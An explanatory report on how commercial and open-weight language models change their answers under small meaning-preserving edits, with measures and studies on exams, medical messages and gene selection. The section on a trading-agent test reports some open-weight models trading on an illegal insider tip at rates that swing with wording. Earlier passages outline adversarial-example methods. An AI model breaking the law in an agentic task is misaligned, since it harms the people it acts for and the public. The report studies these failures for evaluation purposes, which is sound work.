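# Why commercial AI systems are brittle to small input changes, and the case for specialised models

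## What counts as a small change and how its effect is measured

Brittleness is the tendency of a model's output to change when its input changes in a way that should not matter. For example, an AI language model can give a different answer when someone rewords a question or makes a typo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists this among the shortcomings of current general-purpose AI systems, which sometimes give inconsistent outputs to similar or even identical inputs. The weakness matters most where people act on a single answer, as in medicine or defence. One proposed remedy is for such fields to use smaller or specialised models instead of the big commercial ones. Whether that would help depends partly on what counts as a small change and how one measures its effect, and researchers differ on these questions.

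### Models, tokens and prompts

A language model is a computer program that takes in text from a user, called the prompt, and produces text one piece at a time. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks or spaces. The model receives only the sequence of tokens, not the letters in them, so an edit that a reader hardly notices, such as a space in the middle of a word, can change its input from one familiar token to several unrelated ones.

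The model processes the tokens using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) that set the strength of the connections inside it. To train the model, developers run it on a very large set of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data, such as radiology images.

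A general-purpose model is one that a company trains on broad data and sells for many uses, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download to run the model on their own machines. A specialised model is one, of any size, that its developers trained, or trained further, for one field or task. The boundary between general-purpose and specialised models is blurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because such models can serve a variety of tasks, but it is specialised under the definition used here because those tasks fall within one field.

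Brittleness studies usually send prompts directly to a model, such as GPT-5, rather than to a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. They therefore don't measure how the surrounding software might reduce or increase brittleness.

### Kinds of small edit

A perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input, made to test a model. It is a meaning-preserving edit if it changes neither the correct answer nor the information needed to reach it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from Meta, sorts these edits by the part of the prompt they change. The first four rows below are its categories. The fifth is reordering the options of a multiple-choice question, which earlier studies examined.

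| Kind of edit | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typos and spacing | Letters and spaces inside the question | "Which is a chemical change?" becomes "hWahc is a chemical change?" |
| Padding | Characters before and after the text | Five quotation marks at each end of the question |
| Added context | A sentence with no bearing on the answer | An opening line on how eager the user is to know |
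| Paraphrase | Vocabulary or sentence structure | "Myocardial infarction" becomes "heart attack" |
| Reordered options | The order of the choices | The correct choice moves from B to D |

Each row covers many kinds of edit. *perturber*, a software catalogue from IBM Research (Tran, 2026), defines 68 edits in 11 families, including curly quotation marks for straight ones, British spelling for American, and Cyrillic letters for similar-looking Latin ones. The edits change the tokens to very different degrees. In Tran's examples, doubling some of the spaces in a question raises its length from seven tokens to nine, while writing "off" for "of" in another example leaves the count at twenty. Tran built the catalogue because research groups keep writing their own versions of these edits, so "typos" may mean different things in different studies, and the resulting numbers are not comparable.

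The word "small" also needs some care. By default, the typo test in Brittlebench gives every word in the question an even chance of a misspelling. The tests that split or merge words pick each word with a probability of 30%, and the spacing test puts a run of up to ten extra spaces after roughly one character in ten. Few people type that badly. What stays small in these tests is the change in meaning, and the visible change can be large. A figure for "typos" from this suite therefore describes heavy noise, and a single slip of the finger should usually cost less. (When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos on two open-weight models, accuracy fell more or less steadily as the typos piled up.)

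### Accident and attack

People make most typos and paraphrases without choosing them for their effect on the model, whereas an attacker searches for an edit that makes the model fail. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines an adversarial example as an input whose classification can be switched to a class of the attacker's choosing, often by a minimal perturbation. The two situations call for different statistics because random edits can be used to estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong, while a search can show that a failure exists but not how often users will encounter it.

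The difference between random and deliberately designed changes first became widely known through work on images. NIST traces attacks of this kind back to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make an image-recognition network mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for a viewer to notice. The network labelled every altered photograph in one of their figures an ostrich. Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar method in the same year. With handwritten digits, designed distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise some sixteen times stronger made the digits hardly readable, but the network still got 51% of them right. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered a simple explanation in *Explaining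 and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose that a model adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m, and that an attacker can shift each input by at most a tiny amount ε. If every shift goes in the direction of its weight, the effects add up instead of cancelling, and the total moves by ε × m × n. With many thousands of pixels, that total can be large even when ε is tiny. The same reasoning gave them a fast way to produce adversarial images. Theorists are still working on the subject, as the title *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

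A pixel can be made a fraction of a per cent brighter, but text changes only in discrete steps. NIST names this as a main difficulty for attacks on language models, along with the need to preserve the text's meaning. The nearest equivalent of an invisible change to an image is therefore an edit that readers can see but would consider unimportant. Some edits are hard to classify as accidents or attacks. Tran counts lookalike letters as ordinary variation, even though spoofers use them, because the text reads the same and carries no added instruction. Instructions hidden in invisible characters fall outside this class because they change the task.

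### Checking that an edit preserves meaning

Some small edits should change the answer. Replacing "max" with "min" in a question about a list of numbers alters only two letters, but it changes the right answer from the largest number to the smallest. Likewise, a patient who "denies" chest pain is in a different position from one who "has" it. A study that counted changed answers to such edits as brittleness would penalise the model for reading correctly. Stability figures also mean little without accuracy figures, because a model that answered B to every question would be perfectly stable but useless.

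To check how similar a reworded text is to the original, researchers usually have a computer turn each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how closely the lists align. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, argue that this is inadequate for medicine, because "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" can have similar embeddings. They instead test whether each text logically implies the other. They had a language model rewrite each of 200 medical exam questions in ten ways. Three other models, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, then compared every rewrite with its original. A rewrite passed if at least two of the three gave a probability of 0.85 or more both that the original implied the rewrite and that the rewrite implied the original.

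The test is useful because it requires implication in both directions. "The patient has severe chest pain" implies "the patient has chest pain", but the reverse does not hold, so a rewrite that dropped "severe" should fail. Of the 2,000 rewrites, 1,776 passed. Two further language models and a clinician reviewed those, and 1,761 remained. The procedure is strict, though a single clinician made the final decision.

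Romanou and colleagues use a different standard, which depends on the task. An edit must leave the expected answer unchanged and keep everything needed to find it. They focused on the four kinds of edit most likely to do damage (typos, word splits, word merges and the deletion of short function words). GPT-5 judged 2,400 edited questions and found five failures, a pass rate of 99.8%. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. The failures are understandable, since splitting a phrase such as "greater than" can wreck a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make it unclear which quantity relates to which. The study also cites an average embedding similarity of 0.962 between originals and edits, but this adds little if the argument about chest pain is right.

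Tran got a much lower figure for edits of this type. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, judged whether pairs of texts had the same meaning, and a count of changed characters confirmed that the text had changed. Layout changes and padding passed every time, but edits to words passed only 74% of the time. The test used just six source texts, so the exact number is unreliable, and the two catalogues of edits differ. But part of the gap probably comes from the different questions the judges answered. "Do these two texts mean the same?" is a stricter test than "does the same answer still hold?" A badly garbled question can pass the looser test and still be harder to read. The 99.8% is therefore good evidence that the right answers stayed right, but weaker evidence that the edited questions were as clear as the originals.

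### Four measures

The simplest measure is accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the original inputs minus accuracy on the edited ones, in percentage points. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% has a drop of 5 points. Some published drops are worst cases rather than averages. For example, Romanou and colleagues report the drop under the most damaging edit of each kind, so their summary figures are at the high end.

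Flip rate is the share of meaning-preserving edits that change a model's answer to a question. If three out of ten rewordings change the answer, the flip rate is 30%. Alkaeed and colleagues call this measure "meaning-preserving variation sensitivity". It can be calculated without an answer key, because a change from one wrong answer to another counts as much as a change from right to wrong.

Worst-case instability, which the same medical benchmark introduced, is the share of questions that a model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. It depends heavily on how many wordings are tried. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing whether the model is right, 40% of questions would count as unstable with ten rewordings and 64% with twenty, for the same model. Figures from studies that use different numbers of rewordings are therefore not directly comparable.

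Brittleness share takes a little more explaining. Some variation in a model's results has nothing to do with wording: hard questions go wrong and easy ones go right. To separate the two, let Y be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not, across every combination of question and wording. Its variance then splits exactly into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

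For each question, let p be the fraction of wordings under which the model is right. The variance within that question is p × (1 − p), which is zero if the model is always right or always wrong and highest, at 0.25, if it is right half the time. The variance between questions is the spread of the p values around their average. The brittleness share is the within-question variance divided by the total variance. To compute it for a model over several test sets, Romanou and colleagues add up the variances before dividing, so test sets with more variable results carry more weight.

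A small example shows how far the four measures can come apart. A model answers four questions, each in four wordings:

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Fraction correct (p) | Variance within the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
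| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | Average: 0.125 |

Accuracy is 50% under every wording, so the accuracy drop is zero and average scores don't show any effect of wording. But half the questions flip between right and wrong, so the worst-case instability is 50%. With wording 1 as the original, there are twelve edits, and four of them change the answer (assuming the model gives the same wrong answer to question B each time), so the flip rate is 33%. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average variance within a question is 0.125 and the variance between questions is the other 0.125, so the brittleness share is 50%.

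In real models too, a small drop in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. Tran tested several models on 1,172 school science questions after swapping easily confused words, such as "off" for "of". Average accuracy fell by 0.85 points, or about ten questions, but around fifty answers changed on each model because the edit broke some answers and corrected others. When asked "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", one model changed its answer from wind, which is correct, to snow. Someone who asks only one question doesn't benefit when the edit corrects the answer to another.

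One weakness of the brittleness share is that commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a full account needs a third term for variation between repeated runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so any randomness between runs is counted in the within-question term, and they treat their figures as an upper bound on the effect of wording. Alkaeed and colleagues avoided the problem by testing models that they could run themselves. They took the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, a procedure that involves no randomness.

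The other weakness of the share is that, as a ratio, it can be large when both of its parts are tiny. A model might answer 98 out of 100 questions correctly under every wording and the remaining two correctly half the time. Its overall accuracy is 99%, so the total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the within-question part is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. The brittleness share is just over 50%, about the same as for the model in the table, although only 2% of this model's questions are unstable, compared with 50% for the model in the table. Romanou and colleagues report that wording can account for up to half of a model's variance, but this doesn't show whether the model is unreliable on half of its questions or on very few of them.

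## How much commercial models change when their input is slightly altered

On multiple-choice exam questions, the most damaging edits lowered the accuracy of two leading commercial models of 2025 by about six and nine percentage points, while gentler edits barely affected one of them. On other tasks, results have ranged from no change to a near-complete reversal of a model's behaviour. But the biggest reversals came from open-weight models, and some of the edits changed more than the wording.

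### Exam questions with typos, padding and paraphrases

The most detailed figures come from Brittlebench, Meta's test suite. In the version dated 23 October 2026, Romanou and colleagues compared two commercial models with six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, which have between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters. The commercial models were the 7 August 2025 release of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025 according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual ability.

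The suite applies its edits to eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems), LogiQA (logic puzzles) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two require written answers: code in HumanEval and solutions to school maths problems in GSM8K. The commercial models ran only on the multiple-choice benchmarks, once with the original questions and once under each of fifteen edits. Opus ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, and GPT-5 ran at its minimum reasoning setting. The table gives the accuracy drop for each edit in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

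| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (accuracy on the original questions) | 78.64% | 73.97% |
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 |
| Short function words deleted | 4.56 | 8.34 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 |
| Words merged | 1.92 | 3.78 |
| Words split | 1.90 | 3.55 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.87 | 0.77 |
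| Spaces at both ends | −1.46 | −0.83 |
| New lines at both ends | −1.00 | 0.11 |
| Persona added | 0.96 | 4.01 |
| Emotional sentence added | 0.59 | 4.07 |
| Explanatory paraphrase added | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Vocabulary changed | 0.08 | 4.83 |
| Sentence structure changed | 0.38 | 5.66 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.07 | 4.55 |

The study's summary figures are the drops caused by the worst edit in each group. For edits to words, the drop is 6.49 points for Opus (from runs of extra spaces) and 9.32 for GPT-5 (from typos). For paraphrases, it is 0.38 points for Opus and 5.66 for GPT-5. The plain average over all fifteen edits is much lower, at 1.5 points for Opus and 4.1 for GPT-5. Still, a drop of 6.49 points raises Opus's error rate from 21.4% to 27.9%, which is nearly a third more wrong answers.

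The edits behind those worst cases are far heavier than ordinary typing errors. The numbers also come from only six benchmarks, which differ a lot. When Romanou and colleagues recalculated the averages on random resamples of the six, the 95% interval for word edits ran from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Opus and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. These intervals overlap so much that the table doesn't establish that typing errors hurt GPT-5 more than Opus.

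The GPT-5 column needs extra caution. With its reasoning at the minimum, the model scored lower on the original questions than the Qwen 3 model with 8 billion parameters (78.50%), so the figures don't show GPT-5 at its best. (More reasoning may not help much, since it only slightly reduced the losses of Opus.) Oddly, every edit except padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, including spaces around punctuation and fluent paraphrases, which lowered the scores of Opus and the Qwen models by little more than a point at most. Such similar losses from unrelated edits could mean that GPT-5 is generally unsteady at this reasoning setting, or that those runs differed from the baseline run in some other way, but one run per prompt isn't enough to tell.

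The best-known number from the study, the "~21%" loss in its abstract, matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, not a commercial one. Its accuracy fell from 43.48% to 21.87%, slightly worse than guessing on four-option questions, when the researchers put five quotation marks at each end of the question. The same edit lowered Opus's accuracy by 1.87 points and GPT-5's by 0.77. Padding edits like this are where the commercial models did clearly better than the open-weight models, which lost between 5.4 and 21.6 points under the worst padding edit. Qwen3-8B lost more in other tests, dropping 27 points with quotation marks when the prompt also contained worked examples, and up to 45 points on MMLU when the researchers applied two different edits to the same question.

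The finding that a single edit changes the ranking of models in 63% of cases also covers only the six open-weight models, although it sounds more general. Quotation marks and new lines changed their order the most. Of the two commercial models, Opus stayed ahead of GPT-5 under all fifteen edits, although its initial lead was less than five points.

Wording accounted for more than a quarter of the variance in the commercial models' results, compared with roughly half for most of the open-weight ones. Together with the accuracy figures, this share gives a rough idea of how many questions are unstable. Opus was right about 77% of the time across all versions of the questions, which would make its total variance about 0.18 (0.77 × 0.23). A quarter of that is about 0.044. The variance within a single question can't exceed 0.25, so Opus would have to answer at least 18% of the questions (0.044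 ÷ 0.25) correctly under some versions and incorrectly under others. The minimum is somewhat lower if accuracy differs a lot between benchmarks, so one question in seven is a safer estimate. Some of this instability comes from random variation between runs. Still, the estimate suggests that the average loss of 1.5 points is the net result of many changes, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

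On the two benchmarks with written answers, Romanou and colleagues tested only open-weight models. Edits to words cut Qwen3-32B's score on the HumanEval programming tasks from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the broken words into their programs, in lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", which no computer can run. This is a real failure for a coding assistant, but a harsh test of brittleness, because programs depend on the exact spelling of names. On the maths problems, which are a cleaner test, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5% but Llama 3.3 70B's by only 4.5 points, and added context raised Llama's score by nearly 12 points.

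How much of this would survive at more ordinary levels of error? Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, varied the level, with typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. They tested open-weight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and no commercial ones. On MMLU, accuracy fell steadily as the typos increased, and the worst-affected model, Phi-3.5-mini, lost up to 10.6%. On GPQA they found no clear trend, perhaps because the questions were so hard that the models were already getting many of them wrong. One of the smallest models, Gemma 2 2B, even scored slightly above its baseline on a harder version of MMLU. So the cost of a typo depends heavily on the test and the model, and Kodavali and Singh found no clear link with size. (Other parts of their study, such as replacing the correct option with "None of these", change what the right answer is, so they don't measure brittleness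 as defined here.)

### The same instruction in other words

Word limits are as easy to check as exam answers, and people also ask for them in practice. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 short factual requests, each with an instruction to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They changed only the wording of that instruction, collected three answers to each version, and used a program to count the words. They tested nine models on the following four versions, where N is the number of words.

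| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
| --- | --- |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

Hardly anyone would write the last of these, but the third is ordinary English, and compliance with it was 18 points lower than with the first. Negative phrasing can't be the whole explanation, because the third version contains no negative. In a separate comparison with eleven models, the convoluted "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain instruction (50.1% against 49.5%). Chance is not a good explanation either, because a second run of the plain instruction on those eleven models gave 49.2% compliance, within half a point of the first result.

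The full set of thirteen models includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which *M-GATE* dates to 23 April and 28 May 2026, so it is much more current than Brittlebench. But the percentages pool these models with older and smaller ones, such as GPT-4o mini, so an 18-point loss does not describe GPT-5.5 alone. The rankings show more about individual models. Opus 4.8 came first of eleven under the plain instruction but fifth under "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first. Under that wording, 24.1% of all model pairs swapped places, leaving out ties.

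Counting words is also a known weak spot for models that answer without reasoning first, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off. Even the best wording in the table failed almost half the time. Zhan and colleagues have shown that wording still affects how models from the spring of 2026 perform on a task they do badly. Their results don't show whether it would affect the same models as much on a task they do well, where there is less room for an effect.

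### Typos and tone in patients' messages

Some health systems already use language models to draft replies to patients, whose writing styles vary widely. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered about 200 patient cases in nine ways each. Some cases were summaries of cancer patients with a question attached, and others were health questions from Reddit. Five of the changes were mechanical: typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, all lower case and all capitals. For the other four, a small language model swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the tone more hesitant ("maybe", "I think") or made it more "colourful" ("wow", "really").

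Four models answered each message: GPT-4, Llama 3 in two sizes, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The smaller Llama model also reduced every answer, including its own, to three yes-or-no recommendations on whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or have a test or other resource. The researchers sampled each answer three times with some randomness, which let them measure how often a recommendation changed even when the message stayed the same. They subtracted that background rate from their results, which Brittlebench does not do.

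Advice on managing at home changed most. Colourful language changed it 12.9 percentage points more often than resampling alone, typos 7.0 points, extra spaces 6.4 and capital letters 5.4. Advice on whether to come in changed less, with increases of 0.9 to 5.4 points. The direction of the changes matters as much as their number, because sending a sick patient home does more harm than an unnecessary appointment. Averaged over the nine edits, switches towards self-care rose by about 5 points, though typos showed no clear tendency towards less care. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a 7 to 9 per cent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but in the paper that range refers to changes in either direction.

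In a second test, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, with seven of the nine edits and in four formats, including a simulated conversation. Accuracy fell by between 5.2 and 9.1 points in every combination of edit and format. In the first test, overall accuracy hardly changed, because the edits produced new mistakes and removed old ones at similar rates. An audit of accuracy alone would have missed the shift towards less care, as well as differences between patients. After extra spaces were inserted, for example, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

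Some of these edits may change the medical information in a message. A patient who writes "maybe" and "I think" about a symptom may be telling a doctor something useful, and a patient's sex can be relevant even to a condition that affects both sexes (the researchers did remove cases such as ovarian and prostate cancer). Extra spaces and capital letters carry no medical information, so the 5 to 6 points that they added are the best evidence of brittleness here. The larger problem is the age of GPT-4, which first came out in March 2023 and is the only general-purpose commercial model among the four included in the averages.

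Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told MIT News that in follow-up work models were "fragile to changes that human clinicians are not". *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that work, which put 800 versions of patient cases to 36 medical students and four models, again including GPT-4, with the same three yes-or-no questions. Changes of gender and tone affected the models' decisions more than the students'. But summaries and dialogues written by an AI model shifted the students' decisions and left the models' largely unchanged.

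The first of those findings is weaker than it looks because it measures stability by mutual information, which is how much a decision on the original message reveals about the decision on the altered one. The maximum possible score depends on how varied the decisions are, and the models almost never recommended self-care, whereas the students often did. For example, a model that recommends self-care 2% of the time can score at most 0.14 bits, even if no edit ever changes its answer, while a group that recommends it 40% of the time can score up to 0.97 bits. The students could therefore score higher even if they changed their decisions more often. The same problem affects the question about tests and resources, to which the models nearly always answered yes. The comparison also cannot show how one person reacts to a change of tone, because no student saw two versions of the same case.

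### Choosing genes from a fixed table

Scientists often use language models to pick out the important rows of a table. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of genes from a lung cancer dataset. The table showed how much each gene's activity differed between two groups of samples (the effect size) and the strength of the statistical evidence for that difference. In one task, the models had to choose the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Riasat worded this request in two ways, ran each version ten times and compared the lists.

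The two lists from GPT-5.2 had 17 genes in common, those from Gemini 3 had only 3, and those from Opus 4.5 were identical. These overlaps don't establish that Gemini is extremely brittle or Opus perfectly stable, because the two prompts asked for different things. The first told the models to use both effect size and statistical evidence. The second told them to rank mainly by effect size and use the evidence only to break ties. Riasat calls the prompts semantically equivalent but also concedes that they may have shifted the criteria. Under the definition used here, the change was not a meaning-preserving edit, and a model that follows instructions ought to change its list.

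Gemini's behaviour fits that reading. In an earlier task with almost the same wording as the first request, it chose exactly the 20 genes with the strongest statistical evidence. When the instruction switched to effect size, it chose mostly different ones. Opus's list in that earlier task shared no genes with the reference list, and in another ranking task it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. Its identical lists may have been wrong in the same way twice. Comparing the earlier task with the first request would be a fairer test of wording, because the two differ only in a few formatting rules, but Riasat does not report how far those lists agreed.

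The scores for another task are also doubtful. When asked for all genes that passed a strict significance threshold, GPT-5.2 and Gemini got full marks, while Opus got zero for failing to recover the significant genes. According to the paper's appendix, however, no gene in the table passed that threshold. The first two models presumably returned an empty list, correctly, while Opus wrongly named genes. A more modest finding does hold up. All three models gave the same answer on nearly every repeat, even when it was wrong, so a scientist learns very little about whether to believe a model by running it twice.

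### A trading agent with an illegal tip

The largest changes come from a test of how models behave, described in *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* by Aithos, a foundation that studies AI decision-making. The model plays an automated stock trader at a company in financial trouble. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and mentions that management would disapprove of using it. The model can then trade on the tip, which is illegal, or ignore it. Aithos took the scenario from earlier research and produced 36 versions, some with different names, punctuation or sentence structure and others completely rewritten. It tested seven models, released between late 2024 and August 2025, 300 times on each version.

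GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 never traded on the tip under any wording, and neither did GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Violation rates for the other four models, all open-weight, varied widely. Three of them had no violations under one version and rates between 70% and 88% under another. Changing only the employer's name from "Meridian Partners" to "Phoenix Asset Management" raised the rate for Llama 3.3 70B from 43.0% to 88.3%. With 300 trials for each name, chance would rarely shift either figure by more than about six points, so it does not explain the difference.

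Some of the complete rewrites also altered small facts, such as the size of the stock's loss or whether the news was due the next day, so the employer's name is the more convincing example. Relying on a single scenario can also mislead. All four models broke the law more often in the original, published version than on average across the rewordings, so a researcher who used only that version would have overestimated how often they misbehave.

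The result for commercial models is encouraging but narrower than it seems. Aithos points out that constant refusal in one scenario doesn't establish general robustness. A model can be so unlikely to break a rule in one case that rewording the request makes no difference, yet still waver on a less clear-cut case. Insider trading is clearly an offence, and developers train their models to refuse such requests. A borderline request, which the same model sometimes accepts and sometimes declines, would be a better test of whether wording matters.

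### How quickly the figures date

All of these tests used text, and none included Claude Fable 5, which *M-GATE* dates to 9 June 2026, or any later Claude model. Only the word-count study tested models from spring 2026. Of the others, the gene study tested the newest commercial models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5). The two studies of patients' messages tested only one general-purpose commercial model, GPT-4.

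A company that hosts its own model can change the model or the software around it without changing the model's name, so an earlier figure may no longer apply. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with many exceptions, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 questions about spacecraft correctly in March 2026 and failed the same seven every time. In April, with the same prompt and test software, it answered 67 correctly. This gain of almost nine percentage points is larger than the drop that the worst edit in Brittlebench caused in Opus 4.5's score. Anyone who compares a hosted model's score on clean text from one month with its score on messy text from the next could easily mistake the effect of such an update for an effect of the wording.

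## How much of the change comes from scoring, chance and unclear wording

A model's score can change because the scoring program rejects a correct answer for its form, because the model answers the same prompt differently on two occasions, or because a vague prompt allows several reasonable answers. Bad scoring explains most of the largest swings in small open-weight models, and chance explains an unknown part of any result based on single runs. But when people graded the answers by hand, whether the model was right still depended on the instructions for about a quarter of the questions.

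### When the scoring is at fault

The idea that models are extremely sensitive to wording owes a lot to early studies such as *State of What Art?* by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024). They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, and for 25 of the tasks they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instruction about 200 times. On 15 of those 25, they found two paraphrases that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of the small model Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the bigger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On many of the tasks, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the answer key exactly, which Mizrahi and colleagues considered strict but fair.

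Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, make the strongest case that such rules are the real problem. They criticise two common ways of scoring. One is rigid answer matching, in which a program compares the model's text with an answer key. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the usual program counts the words an answer shares with the key, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the key is "50 years". A different prompt can make a model switch from one form to the other, which can lower its score even though the answer is the same.

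The other is log-likelihood scoring. The program feeds the model the question, reads off the probability that the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text, and records the most probable option as its choice, without having it write an answer. This can go wrong when the prompt asks for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B". A model that is about to write "I" gives every option letter a tiny probability, and the most probable letter at that point may have little to do with the one it would have written a few words later.

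Hua and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. A template is the text around a question, such as the instruction and the option labels. They scored the answers once with the usual rules and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. They gave the judge the question, the answer key and the model's answer, and it judged whether the answer matched the key.

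On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% (no better than guessing) to 90%, depending on the template. Scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 28 percentage points to 0.5. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from about 0.3 to 0.92, where 1 means that every template ranks the models in the same order. The judge also cut the standard deviation of the older Llama 2 from 14 points to 2, so newer models being steadier does not explain the improvement.

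This is good evidence that scoring produced most of those swings, but it is weaker evidence about commercial models. Hua and colleagues applied log-likelihood scoring only to the open-weight models. For commercial models, they compared rule-based scoring with the judge on just two benchmarks, NarrativeQA and MATH (mathematics problems). On MATH, the usual scoring program can recognise that two expressions are equal, and its results were already as stable as the judge's. Some of the improvement in rankings also comes from comparing a different set of models. On GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions), the reported correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.90, but the higher figure includes the three commercial models. For the same four open-weight models, it rises to 0.50.

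### Steady averages, unsteady answers

The study's human grading is a better test of its conclusion. Three students marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all twelve templates. The table shows the share of questions that got the same verdict every time.

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
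| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

These figures amount to a worst-case instability of 27% overall and 48% on GPQA Diamond, although Hua and colleagues present them as evidence that templates hardly matter. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 answered 14% of the sampled questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Its average accuracy still stayed close to 90% under every template because the gains and losses cancelled out, as in the four-question example in the first section.

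The 27% is not the risk from a single rewording, because a question counts as unstable if even one of its twelve results differs. The study reports an agreement statistic, Fleiss' kappa, of 0.81 across all the graded answers. This implies that two templates picked at random disagreed on at most about 9% of questions on average. The samples are also small, and the graders agreed less on NarrativeQA than elsewhere. On MATH, the templates differed in their worked examples as well as their wording.

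The twelve templates also left the question itself unchanged, with no misspellings or broken words, so the study does not explain away the effect of typos. Log-likelihood scoring can't explain the commercial models' losses in Brittlebench either, because Romanou and colleagues asked the models to write the letter of their answer.

### Familiar phrases score higher

Log-likelihood scoring has a further weakness when the options are phrases rather than letters, because a common phrase is more probable than a rare one with the same meaning. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) showed this by training one model on English web text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back, which kept the facts but changed the wording. Standard scoring put the first model 2.3 points ahead on ARC-Easy (the easier questions from the same science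 set) and 4.4 points ahead on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model picks the right continuation of a passage.

The paper's remedy, ParaEval, gives each option up to six wordings and scores the option by the most probable one. This reduced the gap between the models on ARC-Easy to 0.1 points, and on HellaSwag it put the model that had been behind ahead by 1.3 points. In one question about ecological relationships, the correct option, "parasite-host", had a log-probability of −4.2 (about 1.5%) and lost to "mutualism" at −3.6 (2.7%). When ParaEval added "parasitism" as another wording of the correct option, the new wording scored −0.5 (about 61%), and the correct option won.

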